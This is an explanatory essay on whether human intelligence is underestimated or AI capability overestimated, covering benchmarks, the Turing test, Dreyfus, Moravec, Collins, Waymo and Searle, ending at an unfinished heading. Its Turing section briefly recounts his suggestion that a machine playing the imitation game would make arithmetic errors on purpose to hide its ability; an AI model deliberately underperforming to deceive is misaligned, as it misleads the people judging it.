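# Comparing human and machine intelligence: is human intelligence underestimated, or AI capability overestimated?

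## What is being compared when people and machines are called intelligent?

Researchers have compared human and machine intelligence since the first electronic computers, and they still disagree about what the comparison measures. In late 2026, the leading AI systems outscore every group of people, including specialists, on standard sets of difficult science questions. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six systems it tried on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, met the institute's standard for an employee. The six included the two highest-ranked systems on Epoch's own index of AI capability.

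Someone impressed by the science scores may complain that critics refuse to credit machines with what they can plainly do. Someone impressed by the office results may complain instead that the scores overstate the machines' abilities, or that ordinary work takes more intelligence than the people who do it usually get credit for. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what "intelligence" means, and more test results will not settle the disagreement about meaning.

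### Scores, abilities and explanations

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. Developers train these models on a very large body of writing to predict text, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and acts over many steps towards a goal. A model can answer a chemistry exam question in a single reply, but making a chart for publication takes an agent, which has to find the data, decide what to leave out and catch its own mistakes. For the Epoch tasks, each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new hire would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

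A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. To include people in the comparison, they need a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The baseline depends heavily on the group and the conditions. "Human level" on a physics exam could mean the level of physicists, graduates in other subjects or passers-by, with or without a search engine and an hour to think. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that added human baselines to the scale behind Epoch's index, interprets its own results narrowly. A model that scores at the level of a "Domain Expert" matches or exceeds the accuracy of human experts on those particular closed-ended tasks, but this doesn't establish whether it could do the expert's job.

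A test score records performance, which is what a person or machine did on one occasion under one set of conditions. Performance can understate or overstate competence, the underlying ability. A pupil who understands long division may fail a test because of a fever, while another may pass by memorising last year's answers without understanding the method. Similarly, a badly worded instruction can hide an ability that a language model has, and a model can appear to have an ability it lacks if the test question was in its training text.

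A capability is something a system can do. Intelligence is supposed to explain capabilities, as a quality that accounts for success across many different tasks and lets an observer predict success on new ones. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any mathematician, but nobody explains this by calling it intelligent. Chess was a harder case. In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in Scientific American in November 2025, Deni Ellis Béchard recalls that the game had served as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it counted for much less in discussions of intelligence. People accepted that the machine could play chess but doubted that its play was evidence of anything more general.

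That doubt has some basis when a system does well on some tasks and fails on others that seem similar to people, as in the contrast between science questions and office work. But Béchard cautions that machine ability may look uneven, and human ability even, only because people have made themselves the standard. Human ability is also uneven, since it combines flexible reasoning with a memory limited by the size of the skull.

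### Four claims about error

Four different claims tend to run together in arguments about this subject:

1. AI is overestimated: people credit AI systems with more than they have.
2. AI is underestimated: people credit AI systems with less than they have.
3. Human intelligence is underestimated: people credit human beings with less than they have.
4. Human intelligence is overestimated: people credit human beings with more than they have.

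Whether AI is overestimated depends on how beliefs about machines compare with what machines can do, and whether human intelligence is underestimated depends on the same comparison for people. Being wrong about one doesn't imply being wrong about the other. A person may think that AI is overestimated and human intelligence underestimated. Another may think that the public has believed too much advertising about AI but has a fair idea of what people can do. Someone else may reject both claims, perhaps because they think AI is underestimated, or because they think common opinion is about right on both.

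*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* comes close to arguing that machines get too much credit, and people too little, for the same reason. The paper defines AI as any arrangement that hands over some human cognitive labour to machines or algorithms, and it argues that such systems often need hidden human work to function properly. On this account, someone who admires the machine is partly admiring that work. The paper also denies that matching benchmarks derived from human data validates a system. The thesis about hidden labour links the overestimate of AI to the underestimate of people, so anyone who rejects that thesis can accept either claim without the other.

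The friend whose opinion prompted Béchard's article thinks AI is underestimated. He believes that most people in 1995 would have called the systems of 2025 humanlike or better, and that people have raised the standard with every success. His complaint is about how people judge machines, and it leaves open whether they judge one another correctly.

Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people are "probably less smart than we think". They grant that humans look highly intelligent compared with other animals, but they use a scale that runs from zero to whatever physics permits. On that scale, they point to a narrow working memory, knowledge that fades without use, and the more than 200 systematic biases described in the psychological literature. Even so, in 2021 they considered humanlike general intelligence in machines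 a distant prospect. Although they think people overestimate human reasoning, they also think people overlook how hard their bodily skills are. Tying a shoelace, for example, involves many millions of signals from muscles, tendons, eyes and the organs of balance, which the brain handles without conscious effort. To check whether intelligence is overestimated or underestimated, one must therefore specify which ability is being estimated and by whom, since engineers, investors and the general public may be wrong in different directions.

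A little arithmetic shows why the claims are so easy to confuse. Suppose that a single scale fitted both people and machines, with people at *H* and machines at *M*, and that an observer believes the values to be *H′* and *M′*. The observer's error about the gap between them is

(*H′* − *H*) − (*M′* − *M*).

An observer who overrates both people and machines by ten points still gets the gap between them right. If the gap turns out to be ten points wider than the observer believed, they may have underrated people by ten points, overrated machines by ten points, or made some mixture of the two errors, and the size of the gap cannot show which. Likewise, anyone surprised by Epoch's result may have overestimated the models or underestimated the work an employee does.

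### Turing's replacement for the question

The habit of comparing people and machines by their behaviour owes most to Alan Turing, a British mathematician who had worked out much of the theory of computing before electronic computers existed. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions came from common usage, an opinion poll could settle the question. Turing thought that was absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

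In the first form of Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator and type their answers to questions. The interrogator tries to work out which of them is the woman, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's place. In the version now known as the Turing test, the judge has to say which of two partners is the human being.

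Because the answers are typed, the interrogator in Turing's game cannot judge by voice, looks or touch. Turing counts this as an advantage because it draws "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He does not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions can cover almost any subject, and his examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he explains later that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose to hide its ability to calculate perfectly, which would give it away.

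Passing Turing's test would be evidence that a machine thinks, but failing it would prove little. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and Turing conceded that a machine might likewise do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. He claimed only that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the imitation game well.

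The year before, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had set a different standard. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that anyone thinks is to be that person, and that people avoid the difficulty by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that examiners already use something like his game, the oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. If a machine could defend its sonnet line by line under such questioning, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call its answers an easy contrivance. This reply is strong against anyone who demands direct proof of feeling, because nobody can supply that proof for another person either.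 It is weaker against someone who holds that people extend the convention to one another because they have similar bodies and ways of life, and so have no reason to extend it to a computer. Turing accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness but denied that anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants hold five-minute conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time, then choose which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73 per cent of the time. They therefore identified the real person in only 27 per cent of cases,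 well below Turing's 70 per cent. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instruction, 56 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, 23 per cent of the time, about as often as the far more capable GPT-4o, at 21 per cent.

ELIZA's share suggests that the outcome depends on the judges and the set-up as well as on the machine. *Beyond pass or fail (2026)* varies the judge. In one comparison, people and GPT-4 judged answers written by people and by GPT-4. A second comparison replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 in both roles. Each comparison had more than 1,900 human judges, who made one judgement each. This design lets the researchers study how a judge tells people from machines, whereas Turing's game measures only how often the judge is wrong.

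### Two families of answer

Passing the test did not end the argument, and Béchard remarks that the news drew little attention. By then many people wanted evidence of competence across many fields, and some wanted a different kind of evidence. *What makes AI ‘intelligent’ and ‘caring’?* describes both the definition and the measurement of intelligence as still contested, with proposals ranging from abstract problem-solving to the ability to adapt to new situations within one's own society and culture. Most of the proposals fall into two groups, divided roughly along the line Turing drew between the physical and the intellectual.

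One family of views holds that intelligence is a way of being in the world. Svensson (2021), in *Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron*, takes this view from Nicholas of Cusa, a fifteenth-century philosopher and cardinal. Svensson objects that people usually use "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow feats of calculation. For Cusa, intelligence depends just as much on the ability to handle the unknown as it unfolds in the present. Svensson concludes that intelligence is organic, and connects Cusa with recent work in neurology, evolutionary biology and cognitive science which holds that intelligence depends on having a body and acting through it. Jefferson's demand for felt emotion belongs to the same family, although he stressed experience where Svensson stresses the body. For these writers, a question set with an answer key leaves out most of what intelligence is, because whoever wrote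 the questions has already decided what the situation is and what counts as dealing with it.

In the other family, intelligence is a capacity that comes in degrees and that tests can measure, whatever the test-taker is made of. Korteling and colleagues define it as "the capacity to realize complex goals", which they worded to avoid building human beings into the definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, keeps human beings as the reference point. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine human abilities, including language, social interaction, creativity and problem solving, and rate AI on each with a five-level scale that leads towards full human equivalence. Two of the nine, manipulation and robotic intelligence, involve the body, which other definitions deliberately leave out. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*,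 takes "artificial general intelligence" to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, and judges Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. Members of this family also disagree about whether one number is enough, as in Epoch's index, or whether a profile of separate abilities describes a system better.

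What it means to overestimate a machine depends on which view of intelligence one holds. If intelligence is a measurable capacity, the machine's score is too high, and a better test can correct it. If intelligence is a way of being in the world, the mistake is to place the machine on a scale at all, and lowering a language model's score from 80 to 60 doesn't fix it. A defender of the second view can therefore accept every published benchmark result without changing their mind. A defender of measurement will ask which task a machine must fail because it lacks a body or a life, and how anyone would notice if it stopped failing.

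## Does intelligence need a body?

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the best-known answer to that challenge. He began criticising AI research in the early 1960s while teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then one of the field's main centres. Dreyfus argued that computers would do badly at ordinary things such as recognising a melody or following a conversation, because people do them with skills that depend on having a body.

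The claim that intelligence needs a body can mean at least three things. The first is that nothing can acquire intelligence without a body, though it might keep its intelligence if it later lost the body. The second is that nothing can exercise intelligence without a body, so a program on a server could not think, however it had learnt. The third is that only some kinds of intelligence need a body, such as a carpenter's or a goalkeeper's. Evidence against one claim may not count against the others. For example, a coach who can no longer swim may still teach swimming well, which suggests that coaching doesn't require the ability to swim now, but the coach might never have understood the stroke without having once swum it.

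### Four assumptions behind early AI

The researchers whom Dreyfus criticised wrote knowledge into their programs by hand, using symbols to stand for things in the world and explicit rules for combining them. These programs solved puzzles and proved theorems in logic, and their designers expected the same approach to work for the rest of human thought. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that only two of them suited programming. He thought significant progress on the other two would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing prototype.

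In 1972 he asked why the designers were so confident. He found four assumptions that he thought they treated as axioms, when each was a hypothesis that might be false.

The biological assumption is that the brain works with on/off switches, as a digital computer does. Neurons do fire in all-or-nothing pulses, but Dreyfus replied that this doesn't make the brain digital. In a digital device, each pulse stands for a symbol. If the information lies in a continuous quantity, such as the rate of the pulses, the device is analogue, and he thought the neurology of his time suggested that the brain was analogue.

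According to the psychological assumption, the mind applies formal rules to bits of information, whatever the brain may be doing underneath. Dreyfus thought this confused a description of a process with the process itself. Astronomers describe the planets' orbits with differential equations, but the planets don't solve equations to stay in orbit.

The epistemological assumption is weaker, and so harder to refute. It allows that people may follow no rules at all, and holds only that someone could write down rules that reproduce what they do. Dreyfus's example is a cyclist, who keeps upright by steering along a series of curves. The curvature of the path, *κ*, should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, *v*:

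*κ* ∝ 1/*v*².

A cyclist going twice as fast can correct the same imbalance by steering along a curve with a quarter of the curvature. Cyclists don't consult this formula, but perhaps a machine could. Dreyfus objected that the formula describes what a successful rider achieves but not how the rider achieves it from moment to moment. He made the same complaint about formal grammars in linguistics, which specified which sentences are well formed but not how people use them on particular occasions.

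Finally, the ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, which a programmer could enter one at a time. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, guessed that ordinary common sense takes about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge", and suggested that doubters multiply that by ten. Dreyfus replied that to recognise a chair, a person has to understand how it relates to other objects and to people. This involves the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture and the fact that everyone gets tired, none of which is easier to isolate than the chair.

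### Rules for applying rules

Dreyfus's strongest argument comes from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, an Austrian philosopher who had once defended a version of the ontological assumption. A rule applies only in some situations, so anyone who uses it must recognise whether they are in one. If recognising this requires another rule, that rule requires a third, and so on without end. Since people do manage to speak and act, something must stop the regress.

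Wittgenstein held that the regress of rules stops wherever the situation makes the meaning clear enough for the purpose at hand. Dreyfus argued that a computer isn't in a situation, so it can stop only at data that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card. The project therefore rests on the ontological assumption that the human world can be broken down into such data. If it can't, the programmer must keep supplying rules forever.

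In a conversation about promising authors, a listener understands the sentence "The idea is in the pen" at once. A program with rules about the size of objects that fit into fountain pens, playpens and pigpens has to reject the sentence or guess. The programmer could add a rule for figurative uses of "in", but speakers could break that rule too and rely on the context to make themselves clear.

The problem of relevance is closely related. A program that stores a million facts has to find the few that are relevant to the current case. Examining every fact would take too long, and a rule for picking out the relevant ones would again need rules for applying it. People rarely seem to search this way. They notice what matters and ignore the rest, often without being able to say how.

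Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe none existed. This is a fair objection to the argument from examples, since someone might always find the missing rule. It is weaker against the regress argument, which is meant to hold for any set of rules. But that argument shows only that something other than a further rule must end the regress. Dreyfus needed a separate argument to show that this something must be a body.

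### Skilled coping

He found it in two twentieth-century philosophers. Martin Heidegger held that philosophers had studied facts in the world but overlooked the everyday activity that gives those facts their point. Maurice Merleau-Ponty located much of this background in the body. To feel that a cloth is silk, for instance, a person has to move their hand in a certain way, with certain expectations. Someone who has learnt what roughness is like can recognise it with a hand, a foot or even a glance, without comparing a list of tactile features with a list of visual ones.

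On this view, a person grasps the whole before the parts. Dreyfus describes someone reaching for a glass of water and getting milk by mistake. The first sip doesn't taste of water or milk, and the drinker wants to spit it out. Once the drinker thinks of milk, they can make sense of the details, including whether it is fresh or sour. A computer of the time would have had to start with fixed details and work toward a conclusion.

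Dreyfus concluded that pattern recognition is a bodily skill and that all intelligent behaviour depends on it. That would make a body necessary both to acquire intelligence and to exercise it. He saw no reason in principle why engineers couldn't build an intelligent agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being, but he doubted that a digital computer could be intelligent, even with wheels and arms.

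He and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, also described how people acquire skills, first in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980). The driving examples below come from a later summary, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004).

| Stage | What guides the learner | At the wheel |
|---|---|---|
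| Novice | Rules about features that anyone can recognise | Changes to second gear when the speedometer reads 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Also, aspects of the situation learnt from examples | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | A chosen plan, which settles what to attend to | Ignores the gears on an exit ramp, considers the speed and decides whether to brake |
| Proficient | An immediate sense of what matters, followed by deliberation | Feels that the car is too fast for a wet curve, then decides how to slow down |
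| Expert | An immediate sense of what matters and of what to do | Eases off and brakes without weighing alternatives |

The Dreyfus brothers held that experts stop using rules, whereas the usual view is that experts still follow them unconsciously. In the brothers' account, the novice resembles a programmed computer. They tested part of this on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, by having him add numbers he heard at about one a second while he played chess at five seconds a move. He more than held his own over a series of games against a slightly weaker, master-level opponent.

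One player's results are weak evidence, but they suggest that strong chess needs little conscious calculation. The experiment could not show whether Kaplan's brain was calculating unconsciously. Chess is also an awkward example for the theory that intelligence needs a body. Kaplan needed his hands to move the pieces, but it is hard to see what else his body contributed, unless we count as bodily the feelings about winning and losing that Stuart Dreyfus thinks a learner must have.

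### What survives against trained networks

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes those strengths until the network produces suitable outputs for the examples it is given. The language models of 2026 are very large neural networks, and nobody writes down the rules by which they answer.

The brothers considered this approach when it was coming back into fashion, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988). They saw that much of Hubert's critique didn't apply to it, because the designer of a network doesn't have to believe that the brain is digital, that people unconsciously follow rules, or that anyone has a theory of the subject the network is to learn. One of their examples is a network that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, trained on family relationships. A few of its units corresponded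 roughly to features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most had no meaning that anyone could put into words.

The epistemological assumption can be read in two ways. A trained network still runs on a digital computer, which carries out a formal procedure step by step, so if the network recognises faces, a formal procedure can recognise faces. But trained networks have cast doubt on the hope that the procedure would contain facts and rules a person could read. In 1972, Dreyfus had already accepted that a program could simulate a randomly connected net of neurons, but he denied that it would be the kind of program his opponents had in mind.

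Networks also end the regress, because training settles how they respond to a whole context without a further rule. Current language models can readily interpret sentences like "the idea is in the pen". This way of responding looks a good deal like Wittgenstein's stopping point, even though Dreyfus would have said that the machine was in no situation at all.

The problem of relevance returned as a problem of generalisation. A network must extend what it has learnt to new cases of the same type, but the examples alone don't fix what counts as the same type. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 8, most people say 16, because each number is double the last, but 14 is also correct if the rule is to add 2, then 4, then 6. People share a sense of which continuation is reasonable. A designer can restrict a network to generalisations the designer finds reasonable, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that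 the network then displays the designer's intelligence. To develop the human sense of what is appropriate from its own experience, they argued, a network would need human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that moves as people do and can be injured.

Language models pick up much of the human sense of what is reasonable without having a body, by learning from the writing of people who do. A model can continue the series with 16 because people usually do. The brothers' inference that a shared sense of similarity requires a shared body therefore fails wherever people have written enough down. It is more plausible for things that people seldom write down, such as how tightly to hold a wet glass.

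The general claim that using intelligence requires a body is hard to defend, because systems with no bodies in any ordinary sense outscore specialists on difficult science questions. A defender can say that answering such questions takes no intelligence, but needs a reason other than the systems' lack of a body.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1972 Dreyfus noted the irony that computers did best at logic and abstract symbols, which people had supposed to be uniquely human, and worst at abilities that people share with animals. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same point in 1988. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to get a computer to perform at an adult level at draughts or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

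Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving the machinery of seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so it is very good and very complicated. People use most of it unconsciously, which makes seeing and moving feel easy. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. It feels hard because the brain is poorly adapted to it, and engineers can match it more easily because there is less to match. The effort of copying a human skill should therefore grow with the time the skill has been evolving.

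If that is right, people have been underestimating a large part of human intelligence, the part they use without effort. Minsky similarly observed that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Early researchers who considered chess and algebra the highest forms of intelligence were ranking abilities by how hard they found them.

The paradox is less reliable, however, as a guide to what will be difficult for machines. Recognising faces and voices is an ancient skill, but trained networks now do both well enough to unlock phones and take dictation. Engineers achieved this once they had plenty of recorded examples and stopped trying to write the rules themselves. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that the paradox has any predictive power, and thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers have found worth working on. The supply of data also explains at least part of the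 pattern, because people have published billions of pages of argument but hardly any records of the forces on their fingertips. A skill that took a long time to evolve may be hard for a machine to copy, but not impossible.

### Can talk replace practice?

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, agreed with Dreyfus that computers lacked something essential but disagreed about what it was. Collins had spent years among physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, and came to believe that he could discuss their work fluently and creatively, although he couldn't do it. He called this ability interactional expertise, as opposed to the contributory expertise of someone who can also do the work. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) considers managers, sports coaches and literary critics as further cases, since they need a practical understanding of activities they may never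 perform themselves.

In 2006 Collins tested his own fluency with a test much like Turing's. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions about the field, and nine researchers who worked in it compared the answers. Seven of the researchers could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. Seven written questions are a small sample, and none tested practical skills such as repairing a detector. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a person can talk well about a practice only after taking part in it.

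Collins held that much of interactional expertise is tacit, and that people acquire it by talking with experts for a long time, not from books alone. He thought it required socialisation, in which a person joins a community and picks up its ways of speaking. Computers don't grow up in communities, so he too expected them to fall short. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) claimed that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test until somebody found a way to embed it in "lived social life". He thought the machine would probably need only a minimal body, though he said that exactly how minimal was "still being worked out".

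The argument over how much of a body intelligence needs came to centre on Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands to explore the world. She had learnt much of what she knew from books that other people read to her, yet she spoke fluently and was well informed. Collins took her as evidence that someone can learn a language, and a great deal about the world, with very little of the usual bodily activity. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body with an inside and an outside, and that it had feelings and moved about among other people, so she could share something of how they dealt with things.

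Selinger and Mix (2004) took Dreyfus's side in *On interactional expertise*, accusing Collins of misunderstanding embodiment, and he answered them in *The trouble with Madeleine* (Collins, 2004). Part of their complaint was that he didn't treat the body holistically enough. Madeleine's case shows how many parts of the body a speaker can do without, if the body is a collection of parts. But if it works as a whole, she still had one, and we can infer little from her case about a machine that has none. By the time of *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), the dispute was partly about whether and how far the ability to enter a community's language declines as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus conceded that both sides had a point but maintained that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

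No human case can settle this, because every human being has a body. Language models come much closer to having none. Their abilities are hard for Dreyfus to explain because they learn from text without hands or eyes of their own, and hard for Collins because they don't grow up in a community. Collins could reply that the five-minute conversations in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human were not a well-designed Turing test. He could also say that training on the writing of millions of people is a kind of socialisation, though that would weaken his claim that books are not enough.

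Collins himself distinguished between a community, whose language depends on the bodies its members have, and an individual, who can learn that language without having such a body. English has the words "grasp" and "uphill" because its speakers have hands and legs. Madeleine could learn what they meant from other people, and perhaps a language model can too. So the community that made the language may have needed bodies to *acquire* intelligence, while a newcomer who learns the language may not.

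Interactional expertise also suggests one way people might overestimate AI. People who talk well about plumbing can usually fix a pipe, since few spend years around plumbers except to learn the trade. Someone who hears a language model talk well about plumbing may assume, out of habit, that it has the same practical skill.

### Machines that move

A machine with a body is a more direct test. In 1972 the robot arms at MIT and Stanford could do little more than pick up blocks. Dreyfus pointed out that reaching is harder than it looks, because points that are close together in space may require very different arm movements. People don't scratch their back by extending the movement they use to scratch an ear. He doubted that a digital computer could calculate fast enough to play a game such as table tennis. In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches against human players,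 beating all the beginners and losing to the most advanced. A digital computer can evidently control a fast physical skill, although this result covers only one game at one table.

Driving is a harder case because public roads contain other people. Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week in several American cities. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company's own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

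The company has an interest in the answer, so the choice of comparable drivers deserves scrutiny, but an error there would have to be very large to turn 18 into 100. Human drivers crash partly because they are tired, drunk or looking at their phones, and these problems don't affect a computer. The low crash rate is therefore excellent evidence that Waymo's cars drive more safely on the roads where they operate, but weaker evidence that they understand traffic better than an alert person does.

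Fortune also reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several of them entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

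These facts are compatible because injury crashes per mile are averaged over a great many mostly ordinary situations, and closed freeways are rare. Nobody has published how often human drivers enter closures by mistake, so we can't conclude from the incident that people are better at avoiding them. A software update may well prevent another such incident.

Self-driving cars have sensors, weight and momentum, but no muscles, pain or childhood. If driving takes intelligence, then some intelligence that is exercised through a body doesn't need a human body. This counts against the Dreyfus brothers' suggestion that sound generalisation may require humanlike needs and vulnerability, although driving requires little physical action beyond steering, accelerating and braking. Cooking in a stranger's kitchen would be a more severe test of their suggestion, because it involves handling soft, slippery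 or breakable things and searching drawers whose contents vary.

The claim that only some kinds of intelligence need a body is thus the easiest of the three to defend, but it is close to trivial if it means only that driving requires a vehicle. It becomes interesting if a humanlike body or upbringing matters for judgement in unusual situations. The closure is a possible example, though it is not clear that better eyes or hands would have helped the car that tried to get past the patrol. Even a learner driver knows what police cars across a road mean, and probably knew it before learning to drive. Dreyfus would have said that the car had no share in the human situation, and Collins that nobody had socialised it.

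## Does intelligence need experience, concern and a life at stake?

Several philosophers and computer scientists think that machines cannot be intelligent in the way people are if they have no experiences, no concerns and nothing at stake. For example, a driver who pushes past a police roadblock risks losing their licence, being injured or causing a death, while the computer in a driverless taxi has nothing of its own to lose.

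What such an argument can prove depends on whether the missing quality shows in behaviour. Call the quality *Q*, and let *F* be some failure that an observer could look for. The lack of *Q* matters to a machine's capability only if, for some *F*,

P(*F* | without *Q*) > P(*F* | with *Q*),

which means that systems without the quality fail in that way more often than systems with it. Researchers can then look for the failures, and the argument loses support if they don't find them. If the probabilities are equal for every failure, the lack of *Q* cannot show that people overestimate what machines can do. It may still show that people describe human intelligence too narrowly, by listing what it achieves and leaving out the rest.

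### Searle's Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle built his argument around a machine that never fails. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he accepts weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, but attacks strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burnt to a crisp and leaves angrily without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, a detail missing from the story.

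Searle imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are background knowledge about restaurants, a story and some questions, and the rules are a program. By following them, he hands back answers as good as a native speaker's. He reasons as follows:

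1. In the room, Searle does everything that a computer running the program does.
2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. So no computer understands Chinese merely because it runs the program.

Searle's explanation is that the rules deal only with shapes, and nothing in them connects the symbol for a hamburger with hamburgers. Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the connection between a thought and what it is about. Searle considered the brain a machine, so he accepted that machines can think, and he allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might think too. He denied only that anything could think solely because it ran a program.

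Researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is just one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that the man would share in any understanding that went on inside him. Suppose that someone who has never heard of chess memorises a chess program as a set of rules about numbers. By following the rules, they could produce strong moves without knowing that there was a game. Questioning them about chess would reveal nothing about how well the process plays. The man's ignorance of Chinese may reveal just as little about the process he carries out. Searle also answered that the only reason to credit the process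 with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and that whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right, but this shows only that the systems reply is unproved, and his third step holds only if the reply is false.

The example also relies on imagining a man shuffling papers at a comfortable pace. A language model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers needs roughly two hundred billion arithmetic steps to produce one word or part of a word. At one step a second, this would take the man more than six thousand years. Searle's logic doesn't depend on speed, but few people can trust their intuition about what a process that large would amount to.

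A group at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would have causal links with the world. Searle noted that this already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and others move the limbs. He doesn't know this, and the symbols mean no more to him than before. Searle again assumes that if the operator doesn't understand the symbols, the robot doesn't either. But the Yale group claimed that the links would give the symbols meaning for the robot, which doesn't require the man inside it to understand them.

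### The functionalist reply

Searle's argument counts against functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that causal roles define mental states, regardless of what material plays those roles. On this view, understanding a story is a state that the story causes and that combines with other knowledge to produce answers, retellings and surprise when a detail doesn't fit. A functionalist would say that a machine with a state that plays this whole role understands the story. Searle thinks a machine could have such a state without understanding the story.

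William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. In *Will AI Succeed?* he treats AI as the study of how far cognition is computable. Mathematicians have proved that some problems are not computable, but no comparable proof about cognition has won general acceptance, so he sees no logical reason why AI won't eventually match human intelligence. Searle could accept this and still deny that the computer understands anything. He pointed out that a computer can simulate a rainstorm without getting anyone wet. A functionalist can answer that a computer simulating a mathematician's proof has produced a real proof. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like a proof, and nobody has devised an experiment that would decide it.

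The progress of language models can't settle whether the Chinese room argument succeeds either. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* considers them fatal to it, but Searle meant his argument to cover any program, including one that answers perfectly, so someone who accepts it should expect the same exam results and diagnoses from a machine as someone who rejects it. Searle even granted that people would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person, until they learnt how it worked. The Chinese room therefore can't show that anyone overestimates AI capability. If it succeeds, it shows that human understanding involves more than giving good answers.

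### Caring how things turn out

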